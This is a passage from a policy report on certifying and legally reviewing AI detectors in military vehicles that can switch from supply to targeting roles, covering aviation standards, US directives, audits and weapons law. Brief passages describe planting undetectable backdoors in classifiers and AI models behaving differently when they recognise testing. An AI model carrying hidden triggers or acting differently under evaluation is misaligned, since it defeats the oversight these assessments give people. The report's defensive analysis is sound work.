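Test coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. Every picture passes through the whole network, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out. One picture of an empty field would therefore give full coverage of a detector that nobody had ever tested on a person. Certifiers also can't find unrequested behaviour by looking for the code that produces it. If the detector has learned to treat anyone carrying a long object as a soldier, no separate piece of code contains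 that rule.

The two standards bodies examined this mismatch in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they concluded that the traditional methods are not enough on their own.

### Evidence about data, training and envelope

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs at a stated level and handles new inputs. The table shows how the main kinds of evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe apply to the six-mode vehicle.

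| Subject | What developers must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The conditions in which the component should work | Night, mud and snow, seen from a camera at knee height |
| Data | Complete, correctly labelled and representative pictures, with separate sets for training and testing | Enough pictures of people lying down |
| Training | A record leading from the raw data to one particular version | Which training run produced the installed detector |
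| New inputs | A measured limit on errors, using independent data | How often the detector misses people in places it has never seen |
| Installation | The installed version behaves like the trained one | Rounding the weights to fit a small computer has not changed the results |
| Explanation and recording | Enough information for operators and investigators | A stored picture and score for every proposed target |

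Getting from the first row to the second is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component. The assumption that a vehicle works in snow, for example, does not specify how many snow pictures the developers need or whether the pictures should show falling snow. One maker might collect 500 pictures and another 50,000, and both could claim to meet the objective.

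SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its planned standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) treats a model and the data processing around it as one unit. The standard adds a development process for that unit and leaves DO-178C in place for the ordinary code.

The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers work more than what the finished model does. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is reasonable, since a well-documented process can still produce a poor detector. But the measurements depend on the test pictures, and a certifier needs the process records to judge whether those pictures were suitable.

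The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual applications. Collins Aerospace submitted a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, along with a description of its design, envelope, training data and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They deliberately chose an easy case, at level D, in which the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion with little consequence. An operator who has ten seconds and no other view of the object will find it much harder to ignore a bad target suggestion.

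### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's responses were still outstanding in September. A second proposal is due to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA also released a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August.

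The joint standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The texts cover different kinds of learning. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, while in unsupervised learning the model finds patterns in unlabelled data. The table's entry for the scope of the rule proposal comes from Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

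| Text | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's rule proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or cooperate with them | Reinforcement learning, generative AI, hand-written knowledge bases and hybrids |
| EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | It is guidance, so it creates no binding rule |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Supervised learning that ends before the system enters service | Learning in service, reinforcement learning, and any use above level C |

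All three texts cover the kind of learning used to train a detector on labelled pictures. The joint standard's limit on the severity of failures is a bigger obstacle. Developers must assess what a failure could do before using the standard, and they cannot use it if the failure would rank worse than level C. In aviation, a failure that could kill even a few people normally belongs at level B or A, so a detector that helps to aim a machine gun would fall outside the standard.

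Even in Haul, the vehicle could run over and kill a person its learned component fails to detect. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a laser scanner with conventional software that stops the vehicle for any solid obstacle, whether or not the learned component detects it. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends such safety monitors as a way to make a learned component less critical. Targeting has no equivalent safeguard, because no sensor can check that a target is lawful.

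EASA's advice on AI tools that aviation organisations use offers a useful test of whether the operator performs this check in Engage when the confirmation flag is on, as the designers might argue. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such verification. An operator who sees only the detector's box drawn on a blurred picture is not verifying it independently. With the flag off, nobody checks at all, and the vehicle would belong to the advanced automation that EASA's first rule proposal leaves out.

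### Military systems and the EU AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes but covers those sold for both military and civilian use. A company that sold an unarmed hauler to both farmers and an army might therefore have to meet requirements that the maker of the armed version could ignore, even if both vehicles had the same detector.

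Civil standards can still reach military systems through national military regulators. The Military Aviation Authority directs British applicants to EASA's guidance and the joint committee's work. It recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined envelope, and it warns that systems that adapt in service would pose significant certification challenges. It also considers it infeasible to test an AI component in every foreseeable condition, so developers should assume that it may behave anomalously and limit the consequences.

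The notice applies to equipment that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority did not write it specifically to cover logistics information systems, but suggests that its principles may be useful there. Software that plans deliveries could therefore enter service without this scrutiny and later take on a targeting function.

### Five levels of access

A certifier's conclusions depend on what the developer will show. EASA suggests that authorities consider what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, but leaves the decision to them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries, and argued that auditors could examine a system far more thoroughly if they also had its weights and information about its development.

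The detector shared by Haul and Engage illustrates what each level of access adds. Suppose it gives every object a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In Haul, the vehicle brakes if an object's score for "person" reaches 0.2. In Engage, it proposes the object as a target if the score for a stored type of military truck reaches 0.9.

An assessor who can only query the system submits pictures and learns whether the vehicle would brake or propose a target. If the detector proposes none of 299 varied civilian lorries, the assessor can claim an error rate below 1 percent for lorries like those. The assessor cannot tell how close any of them came to being proposed, because a lorry that scored 0.88 gives the same result as one that scored 0.05.

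Queries are also a poor defence against a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a trainer can plant a hidden trigger in any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an assessor limited to queries could not feasibly find any input that reveals the trigger. For certain simple types of network, even an assessor with the weights and training data could not feasibly detect it.

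An assessor who also receives confidence scores can see near misses. If fog raises a lorry's score from 0.60 to 0.88, the assessor knows to try thicker fog. The assessor can also use the scores to work out, without new trials, what would happen if a unit lowered the Engage threshold to 0.7. If 500 objects score about 0.9 but only 400 are military trucks, the assessor learns that the detector is overconfident. But a high score may still be wrong for a vehicle unlike any in the test pictures, and the assessor cannot tell from the score which features produced it.

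An assessor who has the model's weights can search for weaknesses much faster than one who can only query it. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and measuring how each one affects the score would take more than 900,000 queries. With the weights, a computer can calculate all these effects at once, in about the time it takes to classify a few pictures. The assessor can then look for a paint pattern that makes a civilian lorry resemble a target, or one that stops the braking system from detecting a soldier. The weights also make it possible to formally prove limited properties of the model. The assessor can also run tests without showing the developer the pictures used.

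The assessor needs the training data to check whether any test pictures were used to train the detector, because this cannot be determined from the weights. Suppose the developer reports 350 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, an error rate of 3.5 percent, but the assessor finds that 3,000 of those pictures were also in the training set and that the detector classified all of them correctly. The error rate on the 7,000 new pictures is then 5 percent. With the data, the assessor can also count the pictures relevant to each mode. A set of 200,000 pictures from driving cameras may be ample for Haul but contain almost nothing that resembles the view through a gun sight. The assessor still has to trust that the developer handed over the complete set. Retraining on it would be only a rough check, since the new model may differ even if the set is complete.

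Development records show what the developer tried and rejected. Suppose a team trained 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 5 percent, and tested them all on the same 1,000 pictures. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the lowest measured error rate would typically be about 3.7 percent by luck alone. Someone who saw a report on only the winning version would have no reason to doubt that figure. The records may also list known defects and show whether anyone designed the detector for targeting or just connected it to the gun later. They cannot show how the detector will respond to conditions the team did not think of.

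Casper and colleagues conclude that people can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had. They also suggest ways to protect a developer's secrets, such as letting auditors work at a secure site. This could work for a ministry and its own contractor, but rival states would be far more reluctant to accept it.

### The same file in new conditions

A certificate applies to a specific version of a component. A cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of a file, can identify that version. The assessor must calculate the hash from the installed file, because a compromised vehicle could report the expected value.

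A matching hash does not show how those weights will perform in new conditions. If the enemy adopts a new uniform or snow falls, the model's error rate may double even though the file is unchanged. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include this kind of decline after deployment among the problems that existing rules for autonomous weapons were not designed to handle.

The hash may also cover too little. If the thresholds are in a separate settings file, a soldier can lower the Engage threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the hash of the weights. The software that crops and brightens pictures before the detector receives them also affects the results. A useful certificate needs hashes of the weights, the settings file and this software, along with a description of the camera and the computer. EASA's guidance requires developers to analyse the effect of any change to the computer or software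 that runs the model, because earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

Regulators can deal with later changes in several ways.

| Approach | What happens after approval | Weakness for a vehicle that changes role |
|---|---|---|
| Re-certification | The certifier repeats the assessment after each change | It may take longer than the time between updates |
| Pre-agreed change plan | The developer makes changes of an approved kind and runs agreed tests | A developer may present a new role as a minor change |
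| Expiring approval | The approval lapses on a date or under a stated condition | The vehicle may become unsafe before then |
| Registered model state | The approval depends on the installed model matching a register | A new gun can leave the model unchanged |

The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts change plans for medical devices that use AI. A similar plan for the six-mode vehicle might let the developers add pictures of bushes to the training data, provided the new detector misses no more people than the old one. But because Haul and Engage share the detector, the plan would need targeting tests too, which would remove most of its advantage. With separate detectors, a certifier could agree to a plan that covers only driving.

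An approval can expire after a fixed period, such as six months, or when conditions change, such as when snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage. A fixed period is easier to enforce, but a change in conditions is more closely related to the risk. Either limit can fail in wartime, because a commander who needs the vehicle will want an extension and the certifier may have no time to examine the request.

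In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) proposed in November that an armed force register each autonomous system, along with the state of its model, and tie the weapons review to that entry. Later checks would compare the system in use with the registered one. A system that had changed without authorisation by learning in service could lose its permission to act or have that permission narrowed. The researchers argue that retraining should trigger the legal duty to review a weapon again, because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use.

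This would close a gap, since a legal reviewer working from a file may never hear about an update. But a change would go unnoticed until the next check, and withdrawing permission may take time. In the paper's fictional example, a rescue drone loses contact in the mountains, and a withdrawal reaches it only when the link returns. Until then, limits set before launch restrict what it can do.

The register would also have to record the payload, the thresholds, the stored target profiles and the mode table, as well as the model. If a brigade mounts a gun on a carrier, the detector's weights may not change, and an unarmed carrier may have no weapons review to tie to the entry. Blycha and colleagues also propose comparing a system's behaviour with an expected pattern, which might reveal some effects of new surroundings. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation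 among their open questions, so there is no evidence yet that the scheme would work for an armed vehicle.

### The value of a certificate

An outside certifier can choose test pictures that the developer has never seen, and has less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. If two makers each report 98 percent accuracy on their own pictures, a ministry learns little about which detector is better, but a certifier can compare them fairly by testing both on the same set. Certification also forces developers to keep records, including the exact model and data that investigators would need after an accident.

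The main danger is that people will read more into a certificate than the assessment supports. A brigade that hears its carrier has a "certified detector" may assume the detector is good enough for targeting. The certifier may also have missed something important, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX with an incomplete understanding of MCAS. The risk is greater for learned components because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, current certification procedures offer little clarity about what to measure.

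Some advanced AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a certificate based on test behaviour alone may not describe how such a model acts in service. This matters more for an agent like the fuel planner than for a small image classifier. Certifiers should therefore give more weight, for agents, to controls outside the model, such as a gateway that blocks forbidden tools, and to records from actual use.

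Narrow certificates avoid much of the false confidence and keep most of the benefits. For the six-mode vehicle's detector, one might read:

> With the listed files and a braking threshold of 0.2, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 standing adults within 10 metres, by day on dry ground (95 percent confidence). The assessor had the weights and training data but not the development records. This certificate expires on 1 March or at the first snowfall. The assessor did not examine the detector for use in Observe, Track or Engage.

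An assessor could support each of these statements today. A similar certificate for Engage would need an upper limit on how often the detector proposes a civilian vehicle as a target when an enemy is trying to deceive it, and no random sample of pictures can establish that limit. Until someone finds a sound way to establish it, a certifier should not certify the detector for Engage, even if it has passed every test for Haul.

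## National reviews and audits

A certifier can refuse to certify a vehicle's detector for Engage, but only a government can keep the vehicle out of service. In the United States, that decision rests mainly on an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The policy covers weapons, so it may never apply to a vehicle that enters service as a supply carrier.

### A supply vehicle under Directive 3000.09

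Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the American armed forces develop, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. Its glossary doesn't define "unarmed", so it is unclear whether a supply vehicle with a gun mount counts as unarmed when its gun has been removed.

The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. A supply robot that a crew packs with explosives and steers into a bunker could therefore remain outside the directive, first as an unarmed platform and then as a manually guided munition.

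Mounting a gun on the vehicle brings it under the directive, even if an operator controls everything remotely. If the operator selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs realistic testing and a legal review, but senior officials don't have to approve it. If the vehicle can select and engage targets by itself once activated, it is autonomous and normally needs their approval twice.

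The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed their review. They must also confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use.

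A workshop conversion could miss the first approval, because it never reaches the procurement stage at which formal development begins. The second approval should still apply, since the directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use by any route. But that definition excludes tests and experiments, and a combat trial could be described as either.

### Exemptions that depend on intention

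The directive exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects

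Under the third exemption, a supply carrier could have a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself, provided an operator can intervene and the gun fires only at objects.

| Version of the vehicle | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, drives itself with supplies | No | No |
| Unarmed, but its images help other units find targets | Probably not | No |
| Armed, with an operator who aims and fires | Yes | No |
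| Armed, proposes targets for an operator to choose | Yes | No, unless it has a mode meant for choosing targets alone |
| Shoots down drones by itself under supervision | Yes | No |
| Chooses trucks and fires at them by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |

The last two versions may differ only in their stored target profiles. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, but an outsider would have to inspect the profiles to find out whether a commander had made such a change.

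The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and the six-mode vehicle can choose a target and fire when the confirmation flag is off. But the first exemption depends on how people intend to use the weapon. The vehicle's makers could argue that they intend it to work only with the flag on, and the directive's flow chart would then let them proceed without senior review. They would have to document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. An assessor should ask for both documents and check whether anyone can turn the flag off without new approval.

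The Pentagon said in 2019 that it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Little is public about reviews since then. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. A low number of reviews could mean that few such weapons exist or that programmes have relied on the exemptions. Congress should be able to find out because, according to the Congressional Research Service, a 2024 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

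The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements. Under a more recent law, the Pentagon must also notify Congress of each waiver.

### Testing a new operating state

The directive goes further on mode changes than the Pentagon's manual for testing AI. It requires software testing to identify any new "operating states", and it mentions the "state transition matrix", a table of which states can lead to which others. The table of 14 allowed transitions is a simple example. The directive requires further testing of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require repeating operational testing of the whole system.

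Suppose the makers of the six-mode vehicle add a direct transition from Haul to Track so that crews can respond faster to an ambush. This adds no new modes, but it changes the matrix, removes the minimum stay in Observe, and creates untested routes to Engage. A full retest would be reasonable, but the directive says only that one may be needed.

Both retesting provisions apply "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, so the director decides whether to retest. The Congressional Research Service summarises the provisions more strongly, writing that any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require testing again. The directive does not cover unarmed carriers, so their makers can add modes for years without triggering either provision. Testers may first see a carrier's mode table when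 it is fitted with a gun.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added the flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and required it to review the policy every year. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear which of the 2023 rules will survive. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

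A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident, for instance by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon, so that the host country would expel American forces. He also asked how the new directive would protect against bad targeting recommendations from decision-support software, as well as errors by weapons. The question is a good one because software that only makes recommendations may not count as a weapon system under the 2023 text.

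*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring reviewers closer to the point where command software moves from supply to targeting, but they would still have to decide how much of the software to include. If a route planner supplies one column of a target list, for example, the entire logistics system could become part of a weapon.

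Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force. His argument has some weight because a faulty weapon often endangers soldiers first. It is weaker when errors mainly harm civilians, or when a commander urgently needs a weapon and has no tested alternative.

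A defence official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require an operator in the loop, and it includes an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. An external assessor should work from the text and the approval documents, because "in the loop" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the machine on.

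### The bills in Congress

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment involves. Other provisions would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of safety testing with Congress. Incident reports would be especially useful to assessors, who have very few.

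Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced a separate bill on review and verification, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Much of its wording comes from the directive, but a law would be harder for a defence secretary to change.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews before development? | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The under secretary for research and engineering |
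| Who reviews before fielding? | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The same under secretary, who must consult the vice chairman |
| How long does approval last? | No fixed period, but substantial changes need a new review | Three years, including for "substantially similar" variants |
| Does it cover unarmed platforms? | No | No |
| Does it cover AI that isn't part of a weapon? | No | Yes, though the exceptions blur this |
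| Must testers repeat whole-system tests after a change to the transition matrix? | They may have to | Yes, "when required" |

An expiry date would help, because somebody would have to re-examine the vehicle even if nobody had reported a change. But three years is a long time for a machine that changes as often as Tencore's TERMIT carrier, and the bill doesn't define when a variant stops being substantially similar.

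The bill gives the under secretary for research the approval power that three officials now share. That could speed up reviews and make responsibility clearer. But the under secretary also oversees the Pentagon's AI office, which is trying to speed up adoption, and so could be reviewing systems that their own staff are promoting. Continuing to require the policy under secretary's approval as well would reduce this conflict of interest.

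The bill does not close the main gap for carriers. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability", which could include a delivery planner or a vehicle's detector, but it excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A carrier's makers could cite the exclusion, and a reviewer could reply that the carrier's detector is an AI capability. An amendment could avoid this dispute by requiring a review whenever an unarmed platform is first armed or connected to targeting software.

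It also allows exceptions. The research under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review because of a real conflict. If the defence secretary found that a weapon nobody monitors continuously was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, the secretary could exempt it unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. For that finding to be fair, testers would need to compare the weapon with the alternatives in the same role, so a good safety record from supply runs would not be enough.

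### Testers under the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who buy and use these systems. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to nominate a commander by 7 January.

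For now, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems is leading the work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says this office is responsible for developing technology and for developmental testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The office's dual role isn't unusual, because developers normally run developmental tests to find faults. The task force's role is more troubling, because it would both decide whether a system works in realistic conditions and prepare to deploy it.

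Troops who will use a vehicle make good testers because they know that a crew will leave the arming plug in to save time, and they can test new software within days. But the command's mission is to build up unmanned forces rapidly, and a failed test would slow the buildup, so someone outside the command should set the pass mark for each role before the trial and receive the raw results.

Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill raises the same issue. The National Law Review reports that it would create a similar command with its own budget and operational test authority. The House bill had no equivalent provision. Adopting the proposal could give the new command authority to run tests while leaving the final evaluation to the Pentagon's test office.

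On 1 October, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems, which would bring supply and targeting systems into one organisation. By the 2028 financial year, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of resupply boats, autonomous fires and systems that find targets. A single executive could require the same mode table and log format for all of them, but might also be tempted to reuse a detector and its test results across supply and targeting roles.

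### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports directly to the defence secretary and sends an annual report to Congress, so the developers' superiors cannot simply suppress a bad result. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work was redundant.

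The cut affects how much the office can check, although the director still reports to the same person. Evaluators with too many programmes have less time to attend trials, examine the raw data or ask for another run at night in mud, so they will depend more on summaries from the services that want the weapons.

Cheap vehicles are the most likely to escape the national test office's attention. Under the directive, the office approves test plans for major programmes and others it selects for oversight, and a ground robot may be in neither group. Its makers must still test it, but the office may never see the plan. The office could set aside time for short, unannounced checks of smaller systems, starting with carriers that have recently received weapons.

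The Coons-Reed bill would add to the office's work by making the director responsible for ensuring that every covered system is properly tested. In February 2026 the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI. If the bill covered all of them, the office would have about eight for each of its 46 people. Many would be exempt, but staff would still have to divide their time between the rest and aircraft, ships and missiles.

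### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. GAO auditors examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its "responsible AI" policy. They surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about 10 selected uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

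KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for six projects had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, six principles that include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage.

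The auditors also found problems in the Pentagon's central oversight of AI. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks (45 percent) in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council for sharing solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage, and the Pentagon agreed.

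The counts of tasks and staff are solid evidence because auditors can check them against records. The survey answers are weaker evidence because GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so the results cannot be generalized to all 378. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects giving that answer.

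The answers are also hard to rank, because a team that has identified risks may have looked harder than one that reports none. Officials have a reason to present their own projects favourably, so their admissions are more believable than their reassurances. If an official doesn't know whether monitoring will happen, that is a real problem for a system close to entering service, but less worrying for an early prototype.

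A survey of programme officials can show whether anyone claims to have measured how often a target-recognition system mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and auditors can then ask for the results. The survey cannot establish the error rate itself. For vehicles that change role, auditors could also ask each unit for the dates when it first fitted a weapon and when testers last assessed the vehicle. If the weapon was fitted after the last test, auditors would have a reason to investigate that vehicle without relying on anyone's opinion.

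In a December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's written policies for testing weapons with the practices of leading companies. It found that the policies did not fully reflect practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. Both matter for a vehicle whose software changes every few weeks. Reviewing policy can reveal a missing requirement that affects hundreds of programmes. But staff may not read a good policy, and a careful team may do more than the policy requires, so auditors also need to compare the written rules with how a few vehicles are tested.

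### What triggers an Article 36 review

The directive is American policy, whereas the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a treaty obligation. The obligation also covers new means and methods of warfare, and it begins while the state is still studying or developing them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy, and the directive requires one when the armed forces acquire or modify a weapon with autonomous functions.

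An ordinary supply vehicle is outside the review duty because delivering water is not a means or method of warfare in the usual sense. A carrier with gun mounts is a less clear case. Lawyers review a weapon for its normal or expected use and don't have to consider every possible misuse. But if an army knows that its brigades regularly arm a certain carrier, armed use is expected, whatever the purchase contract calls the vehicle. The army should then send the carrier for review together with the guns its units commonly fit.

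The treaty doesn't list the changes that require a new review. A practical test is whether a change could affect who or what the weapon hits, or how much harm it does.

| Change | Is a fresh legal review needed? |
|---|---|
| A workshop mounts a gun on an unarmed carrier | Yes, even if lawyers have already reviewed the gun in another use |
| A new mode lets the vehicle fire without confirmation | Yes, because a machine takes over part of target selection |
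| The makers retrain a detector used for both driving and targeting | Yes, though tests may allow a short review |
| The makers retrain a detector used only for driving | Usually not |
| A brigade connects the vehicle's driving images to targeting software | Yes for the targeting software, and perhaps for the combination |
| The makers fit a larger battery | Usually not, unless it takes the weapon into a new kind of area |

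Blycha and colleagues would treat any retraining as a trigger for a new review, which is safer than leaving the decision to the developer. But if lawyers had to start again after every update, they could become as overloaded as the testers. It would be better for the test team to compare the old and new versions and send the lawyers a short report whenever target selection had changed. The lawyers should choose the comparison beforehand so that the developer cannot select a favourable one.

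External assessors rarely see these reviews. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish them, and it sets no test standard. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal review procedure. A state could publish a short notice with the system's name, version, reviewed roles and review date without disclosing how the weapon works. If a newspaper photograph then showed the vehicle with a gun that the notice didn't cover, outsiders could ask whether the state had reviewed the change.

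### From ambulance to gun carrier

The law on medical transport is stricter about changes of role. Additional Protocol I requires exclusive assignment to medical transport under the control of a competent authority, but the assignment can be temporary. A vehicle may therefore carry ammunition in the morning and be legally protected as an ambulance in the afternoon, if it does only medical work throughout that second period.

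Selecting Evacuate on a screen does not make the vehicle's assignment exclusively medical if a crate of ammunition stays on board beside the casualty. A mounted gun is also a serious problem. The First Geneva Convention allows medical personnel to carry and use weapons to defend themselves and their patients, but a remotely operated heavy machine gun is difficult to fit within that permission. Removing the arming plug before selecting Evacuate temporarily disables the gun, but an enemy soldier 500 metres away can't see that it is disabled.

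A medical unit or transport can also lose its protection by committing acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties, and passing on military observations from its cameras can be such an act. In most cases the enemy must first give a warning and allow a reasonable time to comply. If images from the evacuation run later helped a brigade find a howitzer, the army would have used its ambulance for reconnaissance. The rules for medical aircraft are more explicit and forbid them to collect or transmit intelligence or to carry equipment intended for that purpose. An evacuation drone with a targeting camera would be a problem under these rules even if nobody switched the camera on.

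Marking the vehicle with a red cross or red crescent helps the enemy recognise it, but the crew must remove or cover the emblem before the vehicle returns to other work. Using the emblem on a fighting vehicle is unlawful. If soldiers use it to win the enemy's trust and then kill or wound someone, they commit perfidy, which is a war crime.

The six-mode vehicle can go from Evacuate to Engage in about 100 seconds. Its designers could make the legal change harder to miss by adding conditions to the guards:

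- To enter Evacuate, the crew must remove the gun and all ammunition, and the vehicle must stop storing images beyond those it needs for driving.
- To leave Evacuate, a person at the vehicle must confirm that no patient is aboard and that the emblem is covered.
- The log must record both changes, with the time and the name of the officer who assigned the vehicle.

An external assessor could inspect all of these steps. They would slow the crew down, and a brigade short of vehicles may decide it cannot spare the time. The brigade may lawfully evacuate its wounded in an unmarked, armed vehicle, but that vehicle has no protection as a medical transport and the enemy may be entitled to attack it. The wounded soldier remains protected as an individual, but this helps little if the enemy cannot see who is inside. Frequent switching could also make enemy soldiers doubt every ambulance they see. A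 separate unarmed vehicle is better for regular evacuation.

### The British approach in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including logistics, office work and weapons. The ministry requires its organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of a project throughout its life.

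This policy would therefore cover a British supply vehicle with a learned detector before anyone mounted a gun on it. By the time a unit proposed a new role for the vehicle, there should already be a responsible officer and a risk assessment to update. Under Directive 3000.09, there might be no file on the vehicle until it became a weapon.

The American directive covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI, so a gun that follows hand-written rules needs the same approvals as one with a trained detector. A policy that begins with AI could give the rule-based gun less attention, although Britain would still have to review it under Article 36. The directive also names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and refers directly to operating states and transitions. A ministry writing new rules could combine the American and British approaches by opening a file for every vehicle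 with autonomous functions and requiring outside approval before the vehicle first enters a targeting role.

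## Inspection by other states

A defence ministry can demand the mode table of any vehicle its own army uses, but an inspector from another state cannot, and that inspector may come from the country the vehicle would be used against.

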